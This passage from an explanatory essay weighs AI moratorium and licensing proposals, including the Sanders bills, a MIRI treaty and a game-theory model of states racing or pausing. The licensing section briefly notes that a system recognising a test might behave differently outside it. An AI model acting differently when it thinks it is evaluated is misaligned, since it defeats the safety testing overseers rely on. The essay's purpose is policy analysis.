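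In March 2026 Sanders had tried a simpler approach with a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop new building until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Violations would be easy to detect because building sites are visible. But companies could still train any AI system in existing data centres, and they couldn't build new ones even to run a hospital's software.

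### When development moves abroad

An American ban binds only people whom American courts can reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the *Statement* appeared. The institute said a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

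The possibility that developers will move abroad is a good objection to a national ban, but it applies equally to a national tax. Suppose the United States charges $10 billion for a training run that endangers everybody, and the developer moves to a country that charges nothing. Americans bear the same risk as before, and the United States collects no money. A tax or ban on sales would affect foreign companies that want American customers, but not a foreign government that wants the system for its army.

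Governments that want either policy to work can restrict exports of chips and chip-making machines, which the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill also want. They can also try to reach an agreement with each other. Some leaders of AI companies say they would stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said much the same in February about slowing down. These promises require little of either man as long as nobody else stops.

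### Whether restraint can serve a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium often say that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to test this claim. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. Racing makes winning more likely. Under the paper's main settings, if the states are evenly matched and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

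This example counts a safe win as 100 points. In the harshest version, the winner takes everything, so a safe loss is worth nothing. In a disaster, both states lose the same number of points, whoever caused it. If each loses 500, a state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 500), or about 8 points. If both pause, each can expect 50.

| Cost of a disaster | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
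|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 57 | 6 | 28 | Both race |
| 500 | 50 | 8 | −43 | −33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 1,000 | 50 | −53 | −104 | −108 | Both pause |

The critics are right about the top row. Each state gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 28 points each instead of the 50 they would get if both paused. In the middle row, a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so a pause depends on each state trusting the other to pause. This is roughly the position Hassabis and Amodei describe. In the bottom row, a state should pause even if its rival doesn't, because a second racer makes a disaster more likely and a disaster would hurt everyone.

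A state does better to keep to a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *C* is the cost of a disaster as a multiple of a safe win, and *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 when the winner takes everything. *P* is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* is the chance that a winner that raced stays in control, and *B* measures how much racing helps. With *W* at 1, *P* at 0.5, *s* at 0.85 and *B* at 1.5, the answer is about 1.6, compared with about 8.9 for pausing alone. If losing is less terrible and *W* is 0.7, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

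Unequal states have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose one state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. It should pause, even if its rival races, once a disaster would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. The weaker state, which has little chance of winning if it pauses, keeps racing until a disaster would be about 3.7 times as bad as that. Between those two levels, only the stronger state pauses.

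Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The most likely reason governments still race is that they don't believe in the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. If a government puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks racing helps just as much, it prefers a mutual pause only when a disaster is at least about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good. The paper gives both states the same view of the danger, so it leaves out the main thing people disagree about.

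The result also depends on the model's assumption that if both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of disaster. That describes a moratorium that succeeds in making superintelligence safe. Under a permanent ban, neither state would win. If both states regarded that as no better than losing safely, they would keep to the ban only if a disaster were at least 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). The model therefore supports a moratorium considerably more strongly than a permanent ban.

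The effects of the model's other assumptions are harder to measure. The states choose once, at the same time, and the model doesn't include inspectors or cheating discovered partway through. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing expert warnings, polls and the safety institutes governments have set up since 2023. Trump's speech to the United Nations is evidence against this.

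### What a ban would give up

The day after the elections, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. He could be right, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI abilities. They list other drawbacks, including losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and secrets leaking through inspections. They say the treaty would also create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they expect that risk to be smaller than if AI development continues as it is.

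The argument about medicine depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a ban would lower the chance of human extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose more capable AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a ban lasts ten years. Then 10 million people would die whom AI would have saved. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800. If AI would have prevented 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths worldwide, the ban would have to lower the chance by more than 1 in 80.

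Two people who agree completely about the value of a cure for cancer may still disagree about a ban because they estimate the danger differently. One who takes seriously the surveyed researchers' median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent will think a ban easily passes both tests, provided that it works, while one who puts the danger at 1 in 10,000 will think it fails both.

For a ban to work, the danger must be lower when it ends, which is hard to achieve. Otherwise, a ten-year ban gives people only ten more years instead of the rest of their lives. Making the eventual system safer takes research, some of which may require experiments on systems the ban forbids. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill has a version of this problem. As The Standard describes it, developers couldn't modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Read literally, this rule would stop them from retraining a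 system to correct a dangerous fault.

Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make it safe. A reader who doubts this claim about safety has good reason to look at milder measures first.

### Licences and proof of safety

Much of the Sanders and Casar bill is a licensing scheme. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop advanced systems and approval before deploying them, and that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet. The middle band of the MIRI treaty, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, works the same way. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing before new models are released.

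A licence can require the developer to show that the danger is small, whereas a tax requires officials to estimate it. This suits AI because developers know far more about their systems than officials do. But a low risk is hard to show by testing. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tests. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result covers only situations like those tested, and a system that recognised a test might behave differently outside it. Barnett adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to turn test scores into a level of risk.

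A licence has the same timing problem as a charge, because a regulator can't test a system before it is trained, and waiting until just before release may be too late. A regulator could partly solve this by licensing training in steps. A developer whose last system passed its tests could train one with twice the computation, have it tested, and then apply again. This gives warning of dangers that grow gradually but may miss an ability that appears suddenly.

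Licences, like safety standards, allow some risk that developers don't pay for. If officials license a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction, the expected harm is $800 billion at $10 million a life, and the developer pays none of it. A government could charge for this remaining risk on top of the licence, reducing the charge to reflect the system's benefits to everyone else. That would discourage developers from taking such a risk just to make a chatbot slightly better.

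If no developer can supply the proof that a licensing rule requires, the rule forbids everything a ban would. Once a developer can supply it, an official can approve the system. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would instead require the developer to persuade Congress to change the law.
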